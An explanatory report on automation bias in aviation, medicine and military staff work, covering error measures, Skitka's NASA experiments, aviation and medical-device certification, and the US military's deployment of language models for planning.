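# What aviation and medicine show about training military staff to resist automation bias

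## Automation bias and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Much of the early research concerned airliner cockpits, where manufacturers had installed computers that plan fuel-efficient routes, monitor the engines and report faults. The research has since spread to medicine, where software marks suspicious areas on scans and warns of dangerous prescriptions. These aids are usually right, and people who have one often do better than people who don't. But occasionally an aid is wrong or fails to report a problem, and its user goes along with it, sometimes while the correct reading is visible on the same panel.

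Military headquarters, where staff officers gather information and draft plans for a commander, are a newer setting for automation bias. These officers can now ask a language model (a program that generates text in reply to written requests) to summarize intelligence reports or propose courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff develops and compares before the commander chooses one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, identifies national security and military operations as high-stakes settings in which the bias is a significant challenge. Aviation and medicine have tried for decades to train people out of it. Whether a given course has worked depends a good deal on what is measured.

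### The terms

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, found that researchers disagree about whether automation bias and complacency are distinct phenomena. The review treats them as interchangeable, but the distinction is useful for designing a course. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A person who hardly ever checks a spell-checker isn't complacent, because little depends on it. Automation bias concerns what a person bases a decision on. Someone can check the instruments as often as they should and still let the system's output determine the decision.

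Either habit can lead to a commission error, which is following an aid's wrong advice despite contradictory information or without checking the other information available. Either can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. The opposite failing is under-reliance, which is rejecting an aid's correct advice. Some authors call this algorithm aversion. A course should aim for calibrated reliance, which means following an aid when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, with few mistakes of either kind. Here is an invented case of each.

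| Term | Cockpit | Clinic | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A pilot accepts the computer's fuel prediction and never reads the fuel gauges. | A radiologist copies the software's verdict on a knee scan without going through the images. | A planner takes a language model's list of river crossings as complete and opens no map. |
| Complacency | A crew glances at the altitude every few minutes in a descent that calls for constant checks. | After months without a fault, a nurse stops comparing the infusion pump's dose with the prescription. | An officer checks one machine-written summary in fifty, though one in twenty has contained a serious mistake. |
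| Commission error | A crew shuts down a healthy engine on a false fire warning while the temperature reads normal. | A doctor reports a torn ligament that the software marked and the images show intact. | A staff sends tanks over a bridge that the model lists as usable, against the engineers' report on file. |
| Omission error | Oil pressure falls, no alert sounds, and the pilot does not notice the gauge. | The software marks nothing and the doctor passes over a visible fracture. | The model's threat summary leaves out an air-defense unit, and nobody who had the source reports adds it. |
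| Under-reliance | A crew dismisses a true terrain warning as a nuisance alarm. | A doctor overrides a correct warning about two drugs. | An officer discards a correct supply estimate and substitutes a wrong one of his own. |
| Calibrated reliance | A crew acts on a true fire warning and, after checking the temperature, ignores a false one. | A doctor accepts the software's correct marks and overrules its false ones. | A planner keeps the model's correct travel times and strikes out the one that assumes a closed road. |

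Automation bias does not always cause errors. A radiologist who copies the software's findings will be right whenever the software is, which may be for months if the product is good. Researchers therefore cannot measure the harm by watching people use an aid that is working. They have to make the aid fail, usually by deliberately placing mistakes in its output (seeded errors), and then record how users respond.

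Questionnaires can't replace observation as a measure of automation bias, because people may not act as they say they would. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

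### Two error rates and joint accuracy

A training study should report both the share of the aid's wrong advice that users follow and the share of its correct advice that they reject. The aid's silence counts as advice here because it implies that nothing needs doing, though a careful study will list omission errors separately.

Suppose a course consists of an afternoon of accident stories, and the students leave convinced that they shouldn't trust the machine. They will follow less of its wrong advice, so an instructor who tests them only on seeded errors will see an improvement. But they will also reject more of its good advice, because they are no better than before at telling the two apart.

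Whether that is a good trade is a matter of arithmetic. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which it is right. Let *a* be the chance that the user ends up right when the aid is right, and *c* the chance that the user ends up right when the aid is wrong. Joint accuracy, the share of all cases in which the person working with the aid ends up right, is then

*r·a + (1−r)·c*

which is just the average of the user's success in the two situations, weighted by how often each comes up.

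All the numbers in this example are invented. An aid answers yes-or-no questions about whether a road is open, and it is right 90 percent of the time, so *r* = 0.90. Before any training, officers reject 5 percent of its right answers and follow 60 percent of its wrong ones. With only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so officers are right in 95 percent of cases when the aid is right (*a* = 0.95) and in 40 percent when it is wrong (*c* = 0.40). Joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895. After a course built on the accident stories, officers follow only 30 percent of the wrong answers but reject 20 percent of the right ones. Now *a* = 0.80 and *c* = 0.70, and joint accuracy falls to 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79. The course halved the rate at which officers followed wrong answers but doubled their overall error rate, from 10.5 to 21 percent. A course that taught them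 to recognize bad answers might raise *c* to the same 0.70 and lower *a* only to 0.94, for a joint accuracy of 0.916.

This is because the aid's right answers outnumber its wrong ones nine to one, so every point lost from *a* cancels nine points gained on *c*. Suspicion can help when the aid is less accurate. The accident stories lowered *a* by 15 points and raised *c* by 30, which breaks even when the aid is right two thirds of the time. If it is right less often than that, these officers do better after the course than before it.

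Joint accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. In the example, suspicion is still better at *r* = 0.90 if following wrong advice is more than four and a half times as bad as rejecting right advice. That may well be true for some headquarters, but somebody should then state the ratio and defend it. Real planning questions also have more than two answers. An officer who rejects a bad route may choose another bad one, and an officer who rejects a good route may find another good one, so *a* and *c* have to be measured from outcomes rather than read off the two rates.

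### An experiment with and without the aid

In the 1990s NASA's Ames Research Center funded an experiment that provides nearly all of these quantities. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, gives the method and the figures. Eighty undergraduates worked one at a time on a computer simulation of flight tasks. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and whenever a gauge entered a red zone, where it stayed for ten seconds if they did nothing. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid that reported these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map always were.

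Each student went through 100 events in eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. The aid gave a correct prompt on 88 of them, no prompt on six, and a wrong prompt on six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Users of the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong prompts, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted those prompts. Only one user made none of these commission errors, and 23 percent made all six. Students with the aid still got more of the 100 events right overall (88.67 against 83.68), because they did better on the 88 events that the aid announced correctly (83.03 against 71.85).

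The published abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) can give a misleading impression of overall performance, because it states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it on a monitoring task. They did so on the events that the aid failed to announce, but they did worse over the session as a whole, according to the figures in the NASA report.

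The NASA report also appears to contain an error. Its discussion section gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65 percent, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which means they missed 41 percent and noticed 59 percent. Aviation Today's summary of the published paper also gives 41 percent missed with the aid, compared with 3 percent without it, and reports that students obeyed 65 percent of false prompts. The 65 percent in the NASA discussion is almost certainly this commission rate, since 3.92 commission errors out of six is 65 percent. The totals support this reading, because 83.03 correct responses on ordinary events, 3.56 on unannounced events and 2.08 on falsely announced events add up to 88.67.

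The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, so *r* in the formula is 0.88. Its users were right on 94 percent of those events and on 5.64 of the 12 where it failed, so *a* = 0.94 and *c* = 0.47. Although the students also had instruments that were always right, they scored 88.67 percent overall, hardly better than the 88 percent they would have scored by always following the aid. The unaided students, who had no prompts to mislead them, got 11.83 of the same 12 events right. Had the aided students matched that, they would have scored about 95 percent. The bias therefore lowered their score by about six points, but the aid still gave a net benefit. With the same *a* and *c*, it would have become a net loss at a reliability below about 77 percent.

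Skitka does not separately report how often students rejected correct advice. The rate cannot have been much above 6 percent, since students responded correctly to 94 percent of correctly announced events. Some of the remaining 6 percent must have been slow responses or presses of the wrong button.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. In a questionnaire at the end, they estimated that it had announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its directives had been correct. The true figure was 94 percent for both. Both kinds of error were more common among students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, and among those who believed it made their responses more accurate. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.66.

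Skitka writes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But her table correlates errors with the percentage of failures that students estimated, and those correlations are negative. Unless she reversed the scale somewhere, this means that students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, which is less surprising. The discrepancy matters little for training, because the students gave their estimates afterwards, and anyone who had noticed several of the aid's mistakes would have both a lower opinion of it and a better score.

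The participants were undergraduates working for course credit, and their aid failed 12 times in 100, far more often than anyone would tolerate in an airliner. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false message show that professionals make commission errors too. A clinical experiment had a similar overall result. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without AI to 96.4 percent with it, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. The bias therefore accounted for fewer than two errors per hundred readings, while using the AI added about nine correct readings per hundred. A course that only discouraged those clinicians from using the software could easily do more harm than the bias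 does.

### Attention as the common cause

Aviation Today lists several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues offered for why people obey an automated prompt when a reliable gauge contradicts it. People choose whatever takes the least mental effort. They make less effort when they share a task, even with a machine, and feel less responsible for the result. They also defer to authority, which a computer can seem to have.

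Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link both complacency and automation bias to attention, though researchers had mostly studied the two separately. Complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for his attention. He attends to the tasks that will go wrong without him and neglects the one that seems to run itself. They argue that automation bias depends in part on similar processes. A user who already has a recommendation pays less attention to the raw information behind it. He may never look at the gauge that contradicts the recommendation, or he may look at it and fail to take it in.

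In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the extent of complacency and automation bias depends on the person, the situation and the automation, and on how these interact over time. Time should matter because, with a good aid, skipping a check nearly always has no consequences, so the user gets no sign that he has begun to skip too many. Parasuraman and Manzey find complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and report that simple practice does not overcome complacency. They also hold that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

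The NASA experiment fits this account only partly. If the students with the aid had shifted attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than those without it, but they did not. They also found the session just as difficult and reported just as much effort. Perhaps they did not use the spare attention for anything in particular.

Romeo and Conti add a complication: earlier reviews found automation bias even in people who had only a single task. In those cases, the bias depends on mental load, and above all on how hard it is to verify that the automation is working correctly. People are more likely to trust it unduly when checking is harder. Romeo and Conti also attribute part of the bias to how people make decisions, including a preference for advice that confirms what they already think. The role of verification is compatible with the attentional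 account, since checking takes attention even without a second task, but it makes aids whose output takes a long time to check a greater concern. A pilot can compare a fire warning with a temperature gauge in a couple of seconds, but an officer who doubts a statement in a language model's output that a bridge will bear sixty tons has to find the engineers' report, and a single draft course of action may contain dozens of such statements.

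## The systems people are trained on: certified cockpit automation, diagnostic software and language models

People can check an aid sensibly only if they know roughly how often it is wrong and what its mistakes look like, and their instructors need a source for that information. For an airliner's autopilot, much of it exists before the first pilot arrives for training, because the manufacturer has to produce it before selling the aircraft. Makers of diagnostic software have to produce a good part of it too. Nobody has published anything comparable for the language models that staff officers now use, and a measured error rate may be out of date within months because the supplier has replaced the model.

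Most cockpit and diagnostic products are bounded automation, meaning they have a fixed function, stated operating limits and tested failure behavior. An engine-fire detector takes in temperatures and gives one of two answers. A general-purpose language model accepts anything an officer can type and could answer with almost anything a person might write, so its function and limits are only those that someone chooses to impose.

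### Certified cockpit automation

A US airline cannot fly a new design of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for it. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards, including one on system safety. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how to comply with the system safety standard, describes it as a general requirement for any equipment or system installed on the airplane, with some listed exceptions. Engineers work out how each system could fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the rarer they must show the failure to be.

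The limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit from a target of less than one accident per ten million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, and allots each a hundredth of that target.

Engineers can't confirm such a rate by flying the aircraft and waiting for failures. They calculate it from the failure rates of components, which they can measure, and from how the components back each other up. Suppose an aircraft has two independent computers, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, well inside the limit. But suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics test it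 every 1,000 hours. When the main computer fails, the backup will on average have gone 500 hours since its last test, so there is a one in 200 chance that it has already failed. The combined rate is then one in 20 million hours, or 50 times the limit.

The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. Its 1988 guidance told designers to assume further failures during the same flight, including latent ones, unless the combination was extremely improbable (FAA, 1988). But the FAA conceded in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, that its existing regulations still allowed it to certify an airplane in which a latent failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. The rule requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such combinations. Latent failures matter to trainers because they make omission errors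 more likely.

This kind of arithmetic works for parts, which wear out and break at measurable rates, but a programming mistake is there from the first flight. For software, manufacturers follow development standards that require engineers to trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. These standards become stricter as the consequences of an error become worse. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore not a measurement of how often the autopilot's program does something its designers didn't intend.

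A safety assessment may also assume that the crew will respond to a failure. As Congress instructed, the 2024 guidance emphasizes clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. For many failures, an instructor can therefore find out which alert the crew will see, what they should do and how long they have. The flight manual also gives operating limits, such as the strongest crosswind in which the autopilot may land the aircraft.

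Airliner pilots need a type rating, which qualifies them to fly one model or a group of closely related ones. To earn it, they study the aircraft's systems, practice handling failures in a simulator and take a test. They then have recurrent training, traditionally every six months for US airline captains and every twelve for first officers.

Instructors base many scenarios on things that have gone wrong. After a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the FAA required airline pilots to practice recovering from full stalls in simulators. Less serious events are useful too. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since 1976, and airlines analyze recordings of routine flights. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, published a manual of evidence-based training, which uses such data to decide what crews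 should practice. The manual sorts aircraft into generations because crews of modern jets get into different kinds of trouble than crews of old ones. All of this depends on many people flying the same type of aircraft, so that an incident on one provides information about the others and a scenario based on it can stay relevant for years.

The system-safety standard also covers machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules. But the usual evidence is harder to supply, because nobody can trace each number inside a trained network to a written requirement. When a design has novel features, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance treats systems that finish learning before they enter service separately from those that keep learning in use. The first kind is much easier for trainers, because it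 will behave next year as it did in the simulator unless someone approves a change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025.

### Diagnostic software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that detects or diagnoses disease as a medical device. It approves each product for an intended use, which specifies the condition the product looks for, the patients and images it is meant for, and who should use it. Most products reach the market through clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA has another route for new kinds of product.

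In 2018 the agency used that other route to authorize IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist reading them. The authorization covered adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and photographs from one model of camera. Doctors were not to use it on several groups of patients, including people who had had retinal laser treatment. In a study of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87.4 percent of those who had more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those who did not. With this information, a trainer knows whom the product is for and both of its error rates, and can put together practice cases in the right proportions.

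A doctor using diagnostic software has to know how common the disease is among the patients in his own clinic. If one patient in four has it, about 74 percent of the software's positive results will be right. If only one in 20 has it, about 30 percent will be, even with the same software, because false alarms from the larger number of healthy patients outnumber the true positives. A doctor who learned to trust positive results in a specialist clinic would need to unlearn the habit in general practice.

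Error rates can also change between hospitals. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67 percent of those who developed sepsis and was much worse at distinguishing them from other patients than its developer had reported. The FDA had not cleared that program, so the result is not evidence about FDA clearance, but hospitals can also use a cleared product with patients and scanners unlike those in its study.

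A company that wants to make a change to a cleared product that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to go back to the FDA. This was awkward for machine learning developers, who like to retrain their models as more data comes in. Under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, a company can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A hospital's software may therefore improve between one training course and the next, but only in ways that the company described and the FDA reviewed beforehand.

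Regulators clear diagnostic software without requiring doctors to pass a test on it, so medicine has no real equivalent of a pilot's type rating. Medicine also has less incident data. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a doctor who misses a fracture that the software also missed may never find out.

### What staff officers do with language models

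Much of a headquarters' output is text. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) divides the work of the staff who handle the Pentagon's daily business into five stages. A task arrives, the agency assigns it to someone, and that person analyzes the problem and produces a deliverable, typically a paper, a course of action or a briefing for a decision. Finally, someone has to see that it gets done. A language model can help at most of these stages, but there is usually no instrument that shows whether its output is correct.

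The US Defense Department, which an executive order rebranded as the Department of War, opened the website GenAI.mil to its workforce in December 2025. It first offered only a version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok. The site already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, according to Fortune (2026). A year earlier, an under secretary had said that fewer than 50,000 personnel used any form of AI at work, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

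The Department of War lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of ChatGPT Mil. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested more specific uses, namely reconciling supply and maintenance updates, drafting transportation requirements, and planning disaster response. Officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the site's models for combat, and all three work with unclassified information, some of it sensitive. Even within these limits, a wrong figure could do harm in a good deal of planning.

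Nextgov describes only security checks on a model before it joins the site. One agency builds the protected computing environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. An instructor can't learn from these checks how often a summary leaves out the important paragraph. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department offers live and on-demand training for each platform. When the site opened, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the workforce that he expected everyone to use AI daily.

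Officers also build their own tools. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* invites all department personnel to make custom AI assistants, or agents, without coding. These agents can carry out several steps of a task, and colleagues can share them. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports that personnel built more than 100,000 agents in under five weeks. Each agent has its own instructions and perhaps its own documents, so two officers in the same corridor may rely on tools with quite different weaknesses.

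Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026, is closer to operations. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, it uses agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The department promises rigorous testing and says that commanders will make every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials expect the network to recommend courses of action. The software company Scale AI is also working on agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test rival courses of action, as Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*. Both work for Scale AI, and they write about its product mostly in the future tense.

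The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which might bring some order to all this, is understaffed. It had filled three of its ten positions in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April, according to an audit covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Owen Daniels of CSET told the newspaper that effective testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limitations. Training also depends on testing, because a course has very little content without test results.

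### The Air Force sprint at Nellis

The best-known evidence on courses of action generated by software comes from a two-week Air Force experiment in September 2025, held at the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis's unclassified site in Las Vegas. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account. Six companies and one Air Force team brought software, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems included long-range attacks, electromagnetic warfare and moving aircraft to other bases. The software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People working without software took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

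Most of the reasons for caution come from Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work and was interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 97 percent figure came from one unnamed company, which had normalized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The organizers had deliberately given the human planners problems outside their normal training, put them under time pressure, and given them about 20 pages of documents to study beforehand. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

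The prepared data matters most for anyone hoping to reach 97 percent in a real headquarters. A year after the sprint, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer was still describing efforts to create a single authoritative source of data, so that people would not have to look in various systems (MeriTalk, *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, 2026).

The comparison is also between the best machine and the typical human, since the Air Force released no figures for the other tools. It didn't publish the number of plans behind the percentages either. A viable plan may also still need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. She trusted the system more afterwards.

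Public accounts do not establish whether the winning tool was a language model. Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact) but remained watchful, particularly when using large language models that may not recognize military jargon. This suggests that some of the tools contained one. But the task involved fuel, timing, routes and combinations of aircraft, which conventional optimization software has handled for decades. A tool could also use a language model to read the documents and an optimizer to build the plan. Until the Air Force or the company says more, there is not enough evidence to cite the 97 percent as the accuracy of a language model, and even less to cite it for the ones on GenAI.mil.

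Even if the figure is accurate, it is only the *r* in the joint-accuracy formula. The published results compare the software with unaided people and do not include how often officers accepted its bad plans or rejected its good ones.

Two months earlier, the same series had tested software that ranks the available weapons for a given target. According to The War Zone, an algorithm produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the algorithm's options were viable. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to an Air Force release that MilitarySpot reproduced. That is about 300 per problem, far more than any staff could check. In one case, according to the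 release, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. An instructor who had built a course around the 70 percent version would then have had to start again.

### How many trials a reliability figure takes

Suppose that a headquarters wants to know whether a model gets fewer than 1 in 100 of its travel-time estimates wrong. It tests the model on *n* problems with known answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, and the errors were independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run would be

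*(1 − p)ⁿ*

To be 95 percent confident that the model's error rate is below *p*, the headquarters needs the chance of *n* trials without a mistake at that rate, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. That means about 300 trials without a mistake for an error rate of 1 percent, and about 3,000 for one in a thousand. If the model makes a single error, the 300 rises to about 475.

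Small tests measure failure rates less precisely than people think. If the 97 percent result at Nellis had come from 100 plans, three of them bad, the true failure rate could still have been above 7 percent.

The headquarters also has to decide what counts as one trial. A draft course of action might contain 40 factual statements. If each is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, about 67 percent of drafts will be free of error. An officer who hears that the model is 99 percent accurate might not expect mistakes in a third of the drafts.

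An error-free run of travel-time estimates doesn't show how reliably a model summarizes intelligence reports, so the headquarters has to repeat the trials for each type of task. It also has to repeat them for each model version, because an update that improves average performance can make the model worse at some tasks. With ten types of task and the three models on GenAI.mil, the headquarters would need 9,000 trials. Grading them at half an hour each would take one officer more than two years, and any new version released in that time would make part of the work obsolete.

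All this assumes that the test problems resemble the real ones and that the graders notice every error, and neither assumption is safe in war. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that an adversary could feed the system decoy formations and spoofed signals, and an error rate from peacetime documents would then no longer apply. Some of the testing could take less work than it seems, though. Computers can grade questions that have a single correct answer, and officers already check some of the models' output. If they chose cases at random, rather than checking only the ones that looked odd, and recorded each check and its result, a large staff might accumulate 300 trials of a common task within weeks.

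Relying on trials would be even less practical in aviation. By the same rule, showing that a catastrophic failure occurs less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of flight without one, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. Manufacturers avoid this by calculating the rate from parts whose failures they understand. Nobody can yet do that for a language model, because its billions of learned numbers do not have individual failure rates. A language model also has no reliable warning of failure comparable to a cockpit fire bell. Most of its failures are latent, in the FAA's terms, because a false statement about a bridge is worded as confidently as a true one.

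### How sharp the contrast is

Certified automation has surprised its users too, most notoriously in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manuals did not mention a function that could push the nose down. Certification gives trainers a long list of failures, but the list may be incomplete, and certification is better evidence about the equipment than about how pilots will understand it. After a surprise, however, the regulator can ground the aircraft and order changes, and airlines can teach the same lesson to every crew that flies the type. If an officer discovers that a language model confuses two kinds of bridge, the finding may apply only to that version of the model, and there may be nobody responsible for telling other users.

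A language model can also be limited in scope. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, an Army specialist describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that helps recruiters with questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. It draws on a curated collection of approved Army procedures and guidance. If the Army also froze the model version, an instructor could write 300 questions with known answers, measure the chatbot's error rate and collect typical mistakes to teach from. The instructor would have to revise the questions when the regulations changed, but hospitals and airlines do similar maintenance.

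A model that drafts courses of action is much harder to confine to a fixed set of documents than one that answers policy questions, because each operation brings new terrain, forces and reports. Even with a fixed set, the model can still misread the documents. Some headquarters are deliberately giving their systems more freedom instead. Army Cyber Command's commander says that his staff check their AI agents' work daily, retrain the agents as needed and give them more autonomy as they prove reliable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Most users don't check that often, but after each retraining, the staff's record of the agent's errors is partly a record of an earlier version.

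Much routine staff work could probably be done with confined tools, and instructors should push for them because a course on a fixed tool can teach the specific mistakes that tool makes. Open-ended planning with a general-purpose model is closer to the last column below.

| What a trainer needs to know | Certified cockpit automation | Authorized diagnostic software | General-purpose language model in a headquarters |
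|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Fixed when the regulator certifies the aircraft | One stated intended use | Whatever the officer asks for |
| Operating limits | In the flight manual | Specified patients, images and users | Rules on sensitive data, but few technical limits on the task |
| Reliability | Calculated for equipment; development standards stand in for a rate in software | Measured in studies, but varies with the clinic | Unknown for most tasks; about 300 clean trials per task and version to show under 1 percent |
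| Failure types | A long list, often with an alert and a checklist for each | Missed disease and false alarms | Open-ended, and usually without any alert |
| Stability over time | Unchanged until someone approves a modification | Unchanged, or changed under a reviewed plan | Can change with any update to the model, instructions or documents |
| Material for scenarios | Incident reports and flight data from many identical aircraft | Cases with confirmed diagnoses | Mistakes that users happen to record, and seeded errors |
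| Required training | Type rating and recurrent checks | Depends on the hospital and the product | Courses available; no equivalent of a type rating |

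## Telling people about automation bias

The cheapest way to train people to resist automation bias is to tell them about it. An instructor can do this in an hour without a simulator, and the lecture needs little revision when a supplier replaces the AI model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the usual rationale that people who know what an AI system can and can't do are better able to decide when to rely on it.

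For a warning about automation bias to work, the user has to recognize when a check is needed and make it, and the check has to expose the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of these three steps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The user then catches 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36 percent of the aid's wrong advice. A lecture that taught the user to recognize every such moment would raise this only to 45 percent, because the user would still skip half of the checks. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message had a similar problem, since they already knew that they should look for other signs of fire.

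### Three kinds of instruction

Skitka's report to NASA includes an experiment that tested instruction with 144 students. They used the same flight simulation as the 80 students in her comparison of people with and without an aid, and received the same warning that the aid, unlike the gauges and the map, could be wrong. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, making 96 crews of one or two people. Over four trials, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

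The experimenters also told one group of crews only that they could check the aid's directives, and told a second group that they had to. They taught a third group that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, and ordered the group to verify every directive. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with each directive.

| Instruction | What the students heard | Average commission errors out of six | Standard deviation |
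|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | They could check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Order to verify | They must check every directive | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Explanation of the bias | People over-rely on aids, and this is how to avoid the resulting errors; they must also check every directive | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Crews who heard the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than crews with normal instruction. They still followed 43 percent of the wrong directives, even though they had heard the warning in the same session and the screen showed accurate gauges. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a significant effect.

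The order to verify seems to have worked on some students and not on others. The standard deviation in this group was 2.12, compared with the 2.0 it would have been if every total from zero to six had been equally common. So many of these crews probably checked nearly everything, while others checked hardly anything.

Skitka reports that the explanation group made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. But her test statistic, an *F* of 12.80, does not fit her figures. *F* is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. With 32 crews in each group, her averages and standard deviations give about 12.6 between groups and 3.3 within them, so *F* should be about 3.8. It could be much higher only if crew size, the prompt and the order of trials accounted for most of the variation, and she found that none of them had an effect. Perhaps the paper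 gives the numerator instead of the ratio.

An *F* of 3.8 is still significant at the usual 5 percent level, as is the gap between the group given the explanation and the group given normal instruction. The gap of 0.72 errors between the explanation group and the group ordered to verify is not significant. This second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, since both groups were ordered to check everything. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that an explanation combined with an order works better than mere permission to check, and weaker evidence that the explanation adds much to the order.

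None of the measures significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is unsurprising for the prompt, because the word "Verify" appeared only when the aid announced something. The explanation did include advice to keep watching the gauges and map when the aid was silent, but the students apparently could not keep that up. People can recall the warning when a directive appears, but while the aid is silent they have to keep it in mind the whole time.

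Although the experiment showed no benefit for omission errors, it was too small to rule out a useful one. With 32 crews in a group and a standard deviation of 1.81, it had only about an even chance of detecting a reduction of 0.9 errors, which is half the average.

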